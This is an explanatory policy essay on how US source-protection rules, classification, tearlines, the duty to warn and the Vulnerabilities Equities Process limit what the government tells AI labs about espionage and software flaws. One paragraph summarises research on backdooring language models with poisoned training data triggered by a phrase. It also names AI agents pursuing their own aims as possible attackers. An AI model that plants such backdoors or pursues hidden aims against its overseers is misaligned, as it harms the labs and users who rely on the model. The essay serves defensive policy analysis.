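# Protecting Intelligence Sources and Secret Exploits While Warning AI Labs

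## What AI labs need to know and why a government withholds it

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, hold assets that foreign intelligence services want. Governments that want the labs to keep those services out often have information that would help, such as that a certain service has taken an interest in a certain lab, or that software the lab depends on has a security flaw. They often withhold it, for two reasons. Sharing some of it would reveal the spy or wiretap it came from. Some of it concerns flaws that the government's own hackers are using, and they can keep using them only until someone fixes them. The problem is acute in the United States because most of the leading labs and several of the world's busiest intelligence agencies are American.

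### What a lab protects, and from whom

A lab's best-known asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, concentrated on them because they are the product of everything a lab has spent on computing power, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and, according to RAND, needs only two more things to run the model. One is computing power, which cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time. The other is the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief might infer from the weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a defender can notice or block their transfer comparatively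 easily.

Research results are much less bulky than model weights. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. These are found in training code, documents, chat threads and researchers' heads, and some are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They are also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state with a large AI industry therefore has good reason to try to steal the method, while a criminal gang could do little with it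 except sell it.

An intruder may also want to tamper with a model without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe attackers who slip poisoned text into a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it encounters a trigger phrase. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The possible attackers they list include states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents pursuing their own aims. Such tampering leaves no missing file for the lab to discover, which makes an outside warning even more valuable.

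In 2024, RAND gave people who debate lab security a common scale by sorting attacks into five "operational capacities". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider, such as a senior researcher, with far less money but far better access. OC4 is about a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the help of a state, which can intercept communications for them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 is a thousand people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. Even the strongest states reserve such operations for a handful of top priorities. Each capacity has a matching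 security level, so a system at SL1 can likely stop OC1, and so on up the scale. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

Labs have the least information about the top of this scale. RAND consulted 32 experts, six of them government national security staff, and found much more agreement about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, eight of which were probably out of reach for anyone below OC4. It included a few methods with no public evidence because several experts said that real cases existed. Many of the national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that plans from published incidents therefore misses most attacks by its most capable opponents, and the people who know about those attacks mostly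 cannot discuss them.

Withholding this information matters mainly because the labs are not yet secure enough to withstand attacks they don't expect. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold a model with strong hacking abilities prompted a memo by Rosen and Covino, *After Mythos*, which still found most frontier companies open to exploitation by highly capable states and criminals.

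A government could respond by setting a security baseline of minimum requirements for AI labs. One way to write such a baseline, familiar from nuclear plants, is to start from a design basis threat, which describes an attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. The description specifies the attacker's numbers, skills, equipment and inside help, and the operator then has to show that its defences would hold. RAND's capacities could serve as a first draft of the attacker, although RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance for security teams and said it was not trying to write a complete standard.

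### Three kinds of secret

Officials tend to call everything they cannot share with a lab "classified", which blurs distinctions that are important to the lab.

Suppose the United States has recruited an officer in a foreign intelligence service, who reports that the service plans to break into an American lab in the spring through a flaw in the lab's remote-access software. The resulting intelligence report may well carry a single classification marking, but it contains three separate secrets: what the adversary intends, how the government knows, and which flaw the adversary would use.

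Agencies use the term "sources and methods" for the people, accesses and techniques that provide intelligence. The recruited officer is one example, and an intercepted phone line or a foothold in the foreign service's computers would be others.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in an information system that an attacker could exploit. A flaw unknown to the vendor and the public is called a zero-day because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is the code or action that takes advantage of a flaw. A lab can fix a flaw without seeing the exploit.

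A lab can still act on a warning that leaves out the source. If the government says only that a foreign service is trying to get one of its people hired onto the team that trains the lab's models, the lab can recheck recent hires and pending offers, cut the number of staff who can reach the weights, and require a second person to approve sensitive access. These measures work equally well whether the tip came from a recruited officer or an intercepted call.

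Or suppose the government tells the lab only that a particular version of the remote-access product has a flaw that lets an outsider skip the login. The lab's engineers can install a fix that afternoon or, if the vendor has none, take the product offline. Their response is the same whether an agency found the flaw through its own research or by watching a foreign service exploit it.

Knowing the source would help the lab judge how far to trust the warning. A tip from a well-placed officer justifies more disruption than a rumour does, which matters to a security chief who has to halt a training run. But an official can convey much of this by stating how confident the government is, and the officer's identity adds almost nothing to the repair work.

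A lab is also better able to discover flaws on its own than to discover an adversary's intentions. Its engineers can search their own systems and may find the same flaw that an agency is withholding, but searching their code won't reveal that a foreign service moved the lab to the top of a target list last month.

### Two conflicts

The government cannot easily tell AI labs about the intention and the flaw while protecting the source, because disclosing one of these secrets can reveal another.

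Warning a lab can expose a source. If the lab acts on a tip, the adversary may notice that a job offer has disappeared, or that the lab shut down its remote-access software a week before the planned break-in. The foreign service will then look for whoever knew about the plan, and if only a dozen people did, the recruited officer is one of twelve suspects. The government could lose the officer and all the officer's future reports, including the next warning to a lab. Even if the lab does nothing, somebody there may talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues brought together ranked human intelligence as their top concern and singled out employees who let sensitive information slip in casual conversation or conference talks, and a warning could leak in the same ways.

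The other conflict is that fixing a flaw in the lab's systems can end an intelligence operation that uses the same flaw. Labs run much of the same commercial software as foreign ministries and armies. Once the government tells the vendor about a flaw, the vendor sends a patch to every customer. The patch makes the lab safer, but an American agency that was reading a foreign ministry's mail through the flaw loses its access as soon as the ministry updates. American agencies have a lot of such access. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that they carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

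An equity is an agency's stake in whether information is disclosed or kept secret. In this example, the agency reading the ministry's mail has an equity in secrecy, and an agency that defends American networks has one in disclosure. The United States weighs the two in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Its public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using it.

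The government keeps some flaws secret even though American companies run the same software. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, defended this in a blog post, which the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017) summarised. He argued that some flaws give the government a way to act against "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go undiscovered. The services at OC4 and OC5 fit that description fairly well.

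Joyce's argument matters to labs because the operation that a patch would end could be the one through which the government is watching the foreign intelligence service that wants their weights. In that case, the flaw is itself the source. A warning about the service's plans might reveal that someone has access to its computers, and a patch would end that access. If the government stays silent, the lab keeps running software with a flaw the government knows about, and the foreign service might find the same flaw. Outsiders cannot know how often agencies face this choice, and agencies are unlikely to publish a count.

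### What the United States has in December 2026

No federal statute sets a security baseline for AI labs. Labs instead operate under voluntary commitments, some state laws, and a good deal of informal pressure.

The pressure comes largely from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order's scheme as explicitly voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, runs a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the order covers. The order also provides for government access to models before release and for a clearinghouse for sharing vulnerabilities. Ropes & Gray expected that companies could come to feel obliged to follow these arrangements.

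The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that it already has. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access, and in the think tank's view the framework built under the order has since been voluntary in name only. That is a fair reading of the government's power over labs, but it is much less clear that the government is using any of that power to change how labs defend themselves. The June episode concerned who could use a model. In mid-October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released the framework. Even which models it covers was an open question, so an outsider could hardly check it for security requirements.

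The public commitments are more limited. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the first deadlines are the end of that month for each company to hire an external auditor and the end of January for it to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls.

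In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which they judged the strongest, is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The laws that labs already have to account for come from states, including California and New York, and none of the three federal proposals would override a stronger state law.

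## How protecting a source changes what a warning can say

American law gives an AI lab no general right to a warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it, but it does require the government to protect the source of that information. Much of what a lab hears, or doesn't hear, follows from that duty.

### The legal duty and the classification rules

A federal statute, as printed on govinfo, the federal publications site, requires the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure. In 2022 Congress strengthened this duty by requiring the Director to establish and enforce policies for protecting sources. Lawyers know the provision as 50 U.S.C. 3024(i), but Congress relettered the section in December 2025 and it is now 3024(h), according to the amendment notes in Counsel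 Stack's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

Because the statute covers only unauthorised disclosure, it does not forbid a warning that the right official has approved. In the same subsection, Congress called for such warnings in general terms by directing the DNI to maximise the dissemination of intelligence, partly by having agencies prepare products with the source information removed, in unclassified form where practicable. The courts have mostly dealt with the duty to protect sources. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a Freedom of Information Act case, the Supreme Court read an earlier version of that duty very broadly and gave the intelligence chief wide discretion over what counts as a source.

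Classification is a separate obstacle. *Classified National Security Information*, Executive Order 13526 (Obama, 2009), sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have the authority to classify, the government must own or control the information, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause.

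In the earlier example of the planned break-in, the recruited officer falls under the category for intelligence sources and methods. The flaw in the remote-access software might fall under another, for vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. The plan would probably be classified too, because it came from the officer. Agencies can also classify a compilation of harmless facts if the facts reveal something together that they do not reveal separately, so an agency could send unremarkable warnings to five labs and still classify the list of all five.

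To read classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Obama made an emergency exception that lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency head judges whether the theft of model weights counts as homeland defence. The agency must still keep the disclosure small, and the information stays classified. A lab's security chief could therefore hear about a planned break-in but be unable to tell the engineers why they have to replace the login system by Friday.

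The agency that collected the information often has a veto as well. By default, an agency that receives a classified report may share it with anyone in another agency who meets the access conditions, without asking the agency that wrote it. The collecting agency can require others to ask first by marking the report ORCON, for "originator controlled". The FBI might then hold a report that names a lab but need the CIA's permission to share any of it.

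The veto is justified because the collecting agency may be the only one that knows how few people had heard of the plan, and so how easily a leak would lead back to the officer. But that agency suffers all the harm of losing the officer and almost none of the harm of a robbed lab, so it is likely to refuse too often. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tries to limit this with *ICD 710*, a directive on markings that requires originators to decide on classification and dissemination controls separately and to use the least restrictive controls that apply.

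### From raw report to tearline

A warning allowed under these rules is usually a tearline, a version of an intelligence report written for wider release that omits the details that would expose the source. The name comes from paper reports, on which the shareable text sat below a line where the recipient could tear the page. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (Directive 208, 2017) and *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209, 2012) set out how agencies should produce such text.

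The officer's tip begins as a raw report of what the officer told a handler, with the handler's notes on how the officer learned it. The collecting agency sends it to a short list of readers and marks it ORCON. Directive 209 requires a threat report with that marking to go out with a tearline attached. If the report is unevaluated and identifies a specific American target or method of attack, the tearline has to be unclassified. On a plain reading, a tip that names an American lab qualifies.

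Analysts next compare the tip with other reporting and write a finished assessment. ODNI wants them to consider release before they start. When similar information of similar credibility exists at several levels of classification, they should use the lowest. If a commercial security firm has noticed the same foreign service probing remote-access software, the analyst should cite the firm. This could help a lab more than any later editing, because the assessment then doesn't rely on a source that needs protection. Agencies should also share finished assessments with private companies when law and policy authorise it. But assessments that draw on all sources are exempt from the automatic tearline, so somebody has to request a tearline for them.

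The lab can't request a tearline itself, because the request procedure in Directive 209 runs between intelligence agencies. The FBI or the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security would have to apply on its behalf. The requesting agency states who will receive the tearline and what they will use it for, and may propose wording. The collecting agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request. It has 24 hours to answer an urgent one, which requires an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. If the collecting agency refuses, it must give its reasons. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency, and agency heads can take any remaining dispute to the DNI.

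If the agency agrees, an editor removes the sensitive detail but may not change the meaning. The remaining facts, judgements and confidence levels must match the original, so nobody can protect a well-placed officer by presenting the tip as a rumour. For unevaluated domestic threats, ODNI also requires a rating of the source as "potentially credible" or "undetermined", along with any context on credibility the agency can safely give.

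Directive 209 lets agencies omit details that identify a source. They may also omit counterintelligence information, covert action, information that a foreign government supplied under restrictions, and sensitive compartmented information, the label for material from especially delicate collection such as many intercepts. A report that a foreign intelligence service plans to steal from an AI lab is counterintelligence information almost by definition, so an agency could comply with the directive and still omit everything the lab needed.

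ODNI seems to have had terrorism in mind when it wrote these rules. The outside recipients it names are mostly police forces and emergency responders, and its most detailed procedures concern terrorism alerts. It did say that tearlines should help people, including those outside the federal government, detect and prevent domestic threats, and a sympathetic agency could interpret that broadly enough to include an AI lab.

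The DNI's place at the top of the appeals process has also become less certain. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that ODNI had put a senior official on leave and was believed to have sent staff on loan back to their home agencies. A week later, DiMolfetta's *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (2026) quoted a former official's warning that Pulte, the acting director, could declassify a lot if he didn't care about "blowing up cyber exploits", damaging foreign relationships or getting people killed. In principle, a director free to declassify anything could overrule a stubborn agency to help a lab. But agencies that fear sudden releases also have a reason to put less in writing, and that effect could be at least as strong.

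### What the lab loses

ODNI lists broad categories that agencies may withhold. In an actual warning, a few kinds of detail tend to disappear.

Dates are an obvious detail to remove from a warning because they can identify the source. If the source heard about a planned break-in at a meeting on 3 March, a warning that mentions 3 March points to the people in the room. If the editor also replaces the date of the attack with "in the coming months", the lab can't bring in extra staff for the right week. It has to stay on high alert for months, which wears people out, or carry on more or less as normal. A missing date does more harm when the break-in has already happened. Investigators then have to search a year's logs instead of a week's, and the lab may have already deleted the relevant ones.

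Quoting an intercepted message is dangerous because it proves access to the message. In 1927 the British government read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets moved their diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, which are unbreakable when used correctly, and Britain's codebreakers lost a source they had relied on for years. Agencies paraphrase for this reason, but a paraphrase contains the analyst's interpretation. If the foreign officers spoke of recruiting someone from "the training group", they could have meant the researchers who train models or the people who run staff courses. The lab would know which was likelier, but it sees only the analyst's paraphrase.

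Agencies also remove the names of other victims. A list of victims would show the adversary which of its operations the agency can see, and warnings that name Americans must also comply with privacy rules. Without the names, a lab's security team can't call its counterpart at another affected company to compare evidence, or find out that both were attacked through the same supplier.

Technical indicators are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that an intruder leaves behind. Defenders value them because detection software can use them to search a whole network quickly. An agency can safely release an address that several security firms have already seen. But if it saw the address only from inside the adversary's own server, before anyone had used it in an attack, releasing it would reveal to the adversary that the server is compromised. The lab then gets a description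 of behaviour instead, perhaps that the intruders tend to log in through contractors' accounts. Skilled staff have to turn that description into a search, which will raise many false alarms. The indicators an agency has to withhold are often the ones the lab cannot buy from any commercial supplier.

### How a defender's reaction exposes the source

Editing a warning can't hide the lab's reaction to it, and that reaction could expose the source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the foreign service thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has betrayed its plan. It knows that labs take their remote-access software offline without notice in 2% of weeks, and that a lab with a warning would do so 80% of the time. A shutdown just before the planned break-in is then 40 times as likely if there was a betrayal. The service's estimate should rise from 5% to about 68%, which is more than enough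 to start a hunt for the officer. If labs instead took the software down for maintenance in 20% of weeks, the same shutdown would be only four times as likely under betrayal, and the estimate would rise to about 17%.

The defender can therefore protect the source by making its reaction look ordinary. A lab could install the fix during scheduled maintenance, or recheck every recent hire, not only the suspicious one. But somebody has to tell the lab to do this, because a lab that receives a warning with no advice on how visibly to respond may well do the most conspicuous thing available. A published security requirement can give a source away in the same way.

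### Ultra and the reconnaissance flights

British commanders faced this problem for most of the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German and Italian military ciphers. The resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, often showed when supply ships would leave Italy for North Africa and which route they would take. If British submarines and bombers had attacked each time with no visible way of having found the ships, the Axis navies would have suspected that their ciphers were broken. So the British regularly sent a reconnaissance aircraft first and let the ships' crews see it, so that the crews could attribute the attack to the aircraft.

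The practice seems to have worked. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, recalled in a 1993 lecture that the enemy believed Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta when it had three aircraft there. The flights only partly explain why the secret was kept, because German investigators who examined the security of the Enigma cipher machine were strongly inclined to trust it and repeatedly judged it secure.

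Protecting Ultra took up scarce aircraft, and a convoy could escape if bad weather or distance kept them away. Early in the war, officials also disguised some decrypts as reports from an invented spy called Boniface, and military staffs who thought little of spies gave the reports too little weight. ODNI requires a released version to keep the original's confidence level, which guards against this problem.

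Crete may be the most painful example. General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the island's defence in May 1941, had Ultra reports of the coming German airborne invasion. His son later argued that Freyberg had wanted to strengthen the airfield at Maleme but was forbidden to act on Ultra alone. The historian Antony Beevor disagrees, arguing that Freyberg misread the reports and prepared for a landing by sea. If the son is right, the rule protecting Ultra kept Freyberg from using an excellent warning.

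The well-known story that Churchill knew Coventry was about to be bombed and let it happen to protect Ultra is probably false. Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, made the claim in 1974, but historians who examined the records found that the decrypts had not identified Coventry as the target in time.

The harm from losing access is better documented. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats, and Bletchley Park could read hardly any of their traffic until December. Allied shipping losses in those months were heavy, although America's slowness to organise convoys along its own coast caused a good part of them.

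### The case for releasing more

The United States gave detailed public warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In early December 2021, American officials described Russian planning for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January they said that Russia had placed operatives to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine as a pretext for war. On 3 February they described a plot to film a fake atrocity using corpses and actors playing mourners. By the middle of the month they were warning that an invasion could begin any day.

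American officials protected their sources by releasing conclusions and withholding the evidence. This hardly mattered for the troop movements, which anyone could check against commercial satellite pictures and videos that Russians were posting from their phones. Like the flights from Malta, those images also gave Moscow another explanation for what Washington knew. There was no similar public evidence for the film plot. When the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for proof of it, the State Department spokesman Ned Price could only say that the government had declassified the claim.

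Russia invaded anyway, so the disclosures failed as a deterrent. Officials credited them with spoiling Russia's pretexts and helping allies agree quickly on sanctions. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can know what would have happened without the disclosures. The warnings also failed to persuade some of the people who most needed them. President Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. France doubted that an invasion was coming, and its armed forces chief, Thierry Burkhard, later conceded that the Americans had been right.

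Some drawbacks of disclosure became public. *The New York Times* reported that American officials had shown Chinese officials intelligence on the build-up, hoping Beijing would restrain Moscow. According to the report, Beijing passed it to the Russians. In April 2022 NBC News reported that the administration had released some low-confidence intelligence, including a warning about Russian chemical weapons, to deter Russia. If a government does that often, recipients will learn to discount its warnings. No loss of a source has become public, but an agency that had lost one would be unlikely to announce it.

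The two cases differ most in how long the intelligence would stay useful. Ultra was valuable for years, and one careless attack could have ended it. Much of what Washington knew about the invasion plan would be worthless once the tanks crossed the border. A warning to an AI lab resembles both cases. The officer inside the foreign service might provide tips for a decade, which is a reason for silence or good cover. But once a thief has copied the weights, the lab can't get them back, so a warning that arrives a week late is worth very little. Risking the source is most justified when a theft is close and the target is a lab's best model.

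### The duty to warn

DNI James Clapper put American intelligence agencies' duty to warn potential victims in writing in July 2015, in Intelligence Community Directive 191. Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) quotes the directive's central passage. An agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must try to warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The duty extends to foreigners. It also covers threats against an institution or place of business, which might at first seem to include an AI lab.

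The duty to warn doesn't help with espionage because it covers only threats of death, serious injury or kidnapping. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015) reproduces the directive's definition of serious bodily injury, which requires a substantial risk of death or serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. Copying model weights causes none of these. The blog post suggested that a serious hack might count anyway, because the NSA had secretly treated threats to property as threats of bodily harm in another setting, but the directive's definition makes that reading hard to support. The duty would apply to a plot to kidnap a researcher or bomb a data centre with people inside, but not to a plan to steal all of the researcher's work.

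Agencies may warn a lab about theft, but they have no duty to. In March 2024 the United States, despite its poor relations with Russia, warned the Russian government that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and the White House later cited the duty to warn as the reason. Gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there about two weeks after the American embassy issued a public alert. Because no such duty covers theft, an AI lab in California has a weaker claim to hear about a plan to steal its weights than the Russian government had to hear about that attack.

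Intelligence agencies can withhold a warning to protect a source, even when lives are at stake. Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) pointed out that in most cases agencies have to warn only if they can do so without compromising sources and methods. Outsiders have trouble finding out how agencies use that exception. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sought records on whether American agencies had known of a threat to him. According to the institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, the CIA, FBI, NSA and ODNI would neither confirm nor deny having such records.

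Congress has since added a record-keeping requirement, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Requirements with respect to duty to warn former senior officials*. An agency that warns an American inside the United States must immediately tell the FBI Director, who must keep a record of the notice. Congress was worried about assassination plots, mainly Iranian ones, and did not change the threshold in Directive 191. The Federation of American Scientists lists no version of the directive later than 2015.

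### Do agencies keep too much secret?

Critics argue that much of this secrecy protects nothing. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) blames vague standards. The State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may then insist that it stay secret, because "damage to the national security" has no precise definition. Harper wants Congress to have the phrase strictly defined, to fine senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and to reward employees who successfully challenge bad decisions.

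The last government-wide count, for 2017, found 58,501 original classification decisions, each a fresh judgement about harm. It also found 49 million derivative decisions, more than 800 times as many, in which someone summarising or quoting classified material carried its markings into a new document. A draft warning to a lab would normally get its classification in this second way, so its author may never have asked whether disclosing the particular sentence the lab needs would hurt anyone.

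Agencies can reasonably reply that an outsider who sees one harmless-looking fact can't know what an adversary could combine it with, and that revealing a date might get the officer in the earlier example killed. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in *Sims*. Agencies can also point out that their rules already favour release. Obama told officials not to classify information when they had significant doubt about the need, and forbade them to classify it to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment.

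The reply is convincing about sources but much less so about other information that carries the same marking. Avril Haines, then DNI, acknowledged in a January 2022 letter to two senators that flaws in the classification system harmed national security by slowing the sharing of information. Officials also have an incentive to withhold too much, because exposing a source can end a career and perhaps a life, and they will rarely be criticised for not writing a tearline. Executive Order 13526 encourages challenges to improper classification, but only from people authorised to hold the information, so a lab that has received nothing, or only a tearline, has no standing to object to what the agency left out.

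## How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides

Leaving the source out of a warning doesn't help when the secret is a software flaw that the government wants to keep using. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials from ten departments and agencies decide whether to "disseminate" information about a flaw, which normally means telling the vendor, or to "restrict" it, which means keeping it inside the government for now.

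### From secret policy to public charter

The process goes back to a classified cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008, which told agencies to plan how the government's offensive skills could help defend American systems. In *After the Flood*, an essay with Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) recalled that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendors. Agencies handled such cases under separate rules until February 2010, when they adopted a common policy, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. The public saw a redacted copy only in 2015, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. By then the government had already described some of its reasoning because of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords from a server's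 memory. Bloomberg reported in April 2014 that the NSA had known about the bug and used it, which the agency denied. *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014) reported that the National Security Council (NSC) then told officials to disclose flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need. Two weeks later, in the blog post *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014), the White House cybersecurity coordinator, listed nine questions for officials who wanted to withhold a flaw. The full charter came out in November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributed its release partly to allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government was withholding.

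The 2017 charter still seems to be in force. In an official copy signed in April 2026, the U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* and the sections printed with it define the process by the document of 15 November 2017 "or any successor document", and no successor has become public. In September 2026, Schlangen (2026) treated the charter as current in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* and wanted Congress to route some flaws from a new federal clearinghouse through the process. A week later, Daniel and Healey argued that the process must change because of the many flaws AI is about to uncover, which suggests that nobody had yet made those changes. A secret amendment is possible. Intelligence agencies must tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they choose which flaws to submit, but they don't have to tell anyone else.

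### From discovery to decision

Suppose NSA hackers find a way past the login page of a popular remote-access product. Under the U.S. government's charter, they have to submit the flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" covers anything the government has found since 16 February 2010, when the original policy took effect. A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor knows about it or information about it is in the public domain.

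The second condition limits the process to zero-days, which much ordinary hacking doesn't need. If the vendor knows about the login flaw but hasn't fixed it yet, the NSA can keep using it without asking anybody in the VEP. The same is true if the vendor has released a patch that half its customers haven't installed.

The NSA submits the flaw with a description, a list of the affected products and its own recommendation to disseminate or restrict. It must do this as soon as is practicable, and this is the only important step on the agency's side without a fixed deadline. Engineers may reasonably need time to confirm that the flaw works, but an agency in no hurry could also take longer than necessary.

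The charter sets a time limit for nearly every step after a flaw is submitted. The secretariat, which handles the paperwork, has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency that believes it has an equity in the flaw has five business days to say so and to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If agencies disagree, their technical experts have seven business days to discuss it. Cases they can't settle go to the Equities Review Board (ERB), which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. The board seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that loses the vote has five business days to contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the NSC's ordinary committee system.

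If the decision is to disseminate, the agency that submitted the flaw should inform the vendor within seven business days where possible. The table adds up the time limits in business days, assuming each step starts when the previous one ends and takes all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Total if all agree to disclose | Total if an agency fights disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat notifies agencies | 1 day | 1 | 1 |
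| Agencies claim equities | 5 days | 6 | 6 |
| Experts discuss | 7 days | not needed | 13 |
| Board meets | monthly, so a wait of up to about 22 days | not needed | 13 to 35 |
| Losing agency contests | 5 days | not needed | 18 to 40 |
| NSC committees resolve the dispute | no limit | not needed | unknown |
| Agency informs vendor | 7 days where possible | 13 | 25 to 47, plus the NSC's time |

An uncontroversial flaw should therefore reach its vendor in under three weeks, provided the board doesn't discuss it at a meeting. The 2010 policy let the board skip that step when all the experts wanted to disclose the flaw. A contested flaw takes five to nine and a half weeks, plus however long the NSC needs. These limits are quick for an interagency committee but slow for a company if attackers have found the same flaw. The vendor also still has to write a patch, for which security researchers commonly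 allow 90 days.

After telling the vendor about a flaw, the submitting agency has to follow up. If the vendor ignores the flaw or is slow to act, the government can take other steps to limit the harm. The vendor may never learn much about where the report came from, and the public usually learns nothing. In January 2020, however, the NSA for the first time let Microsoft publicly credit it with finding a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates.

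If the board restricts the flaw, it must review the case every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. A product may grow from a few thousand users to a few million between reviews, and the annual cycle doesn't require anyone to check for that growth.

### What the board weighs

The charter's Annex B lists the considerations in four groups: defensive equities; intelligence, law enforcement and operational equities; commercial equities; and international partnership equities. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces these groups from Rob Joyce's White House statement.

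Most of the individual questions are about defense. How widely do people use the product, and how much do they rely on its security? What access would an attacker need, and what would the attacker gain? How likely is someone else to find the flaw? Could users protect themselves by changing a setting, and could anyone detect an attack?

Board members also have to consider whether a patch would protect users. Attackers routinely compare a patched program with the old version to see what the vendor changed, then attack customers who haven't updated. Disclosure is clearly the better choice for a phone whose maker can push an update to most users in a few weeks. The decision is harder for an industrial controller that factories leave unpatched for years, because attackers might learn about the flaw from the disclosure before the factories are protected. This is a legitimate reason to hesitate,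 but an agency that wants to keep the flaw could also use it as an excuse, so the board would need somebody with good data on how quickly customers install patches.

The operational questions concern what the government could do with the flaw. Officials ask how useful it has been for collecting intelligence or evidence, how useful it might become, whether it works against high-priority targets, and whether another method would do the same job. They also ask whether disclosure would reveal a source or method, as it might if the NSA had found the login flaw among a foreign service's hacking tools. In such cases, the 2010 policy required officials to follow the rules on protecting sources and to try to lower the flaw's classification so that they could share it.

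The commercial group concerns how much the government's relations with industry would suffer if people found out that it had known about the flaw, and the international group concerns the same damage to its relations with other countries. Any losses to a company's customers belong under the defensive heading.

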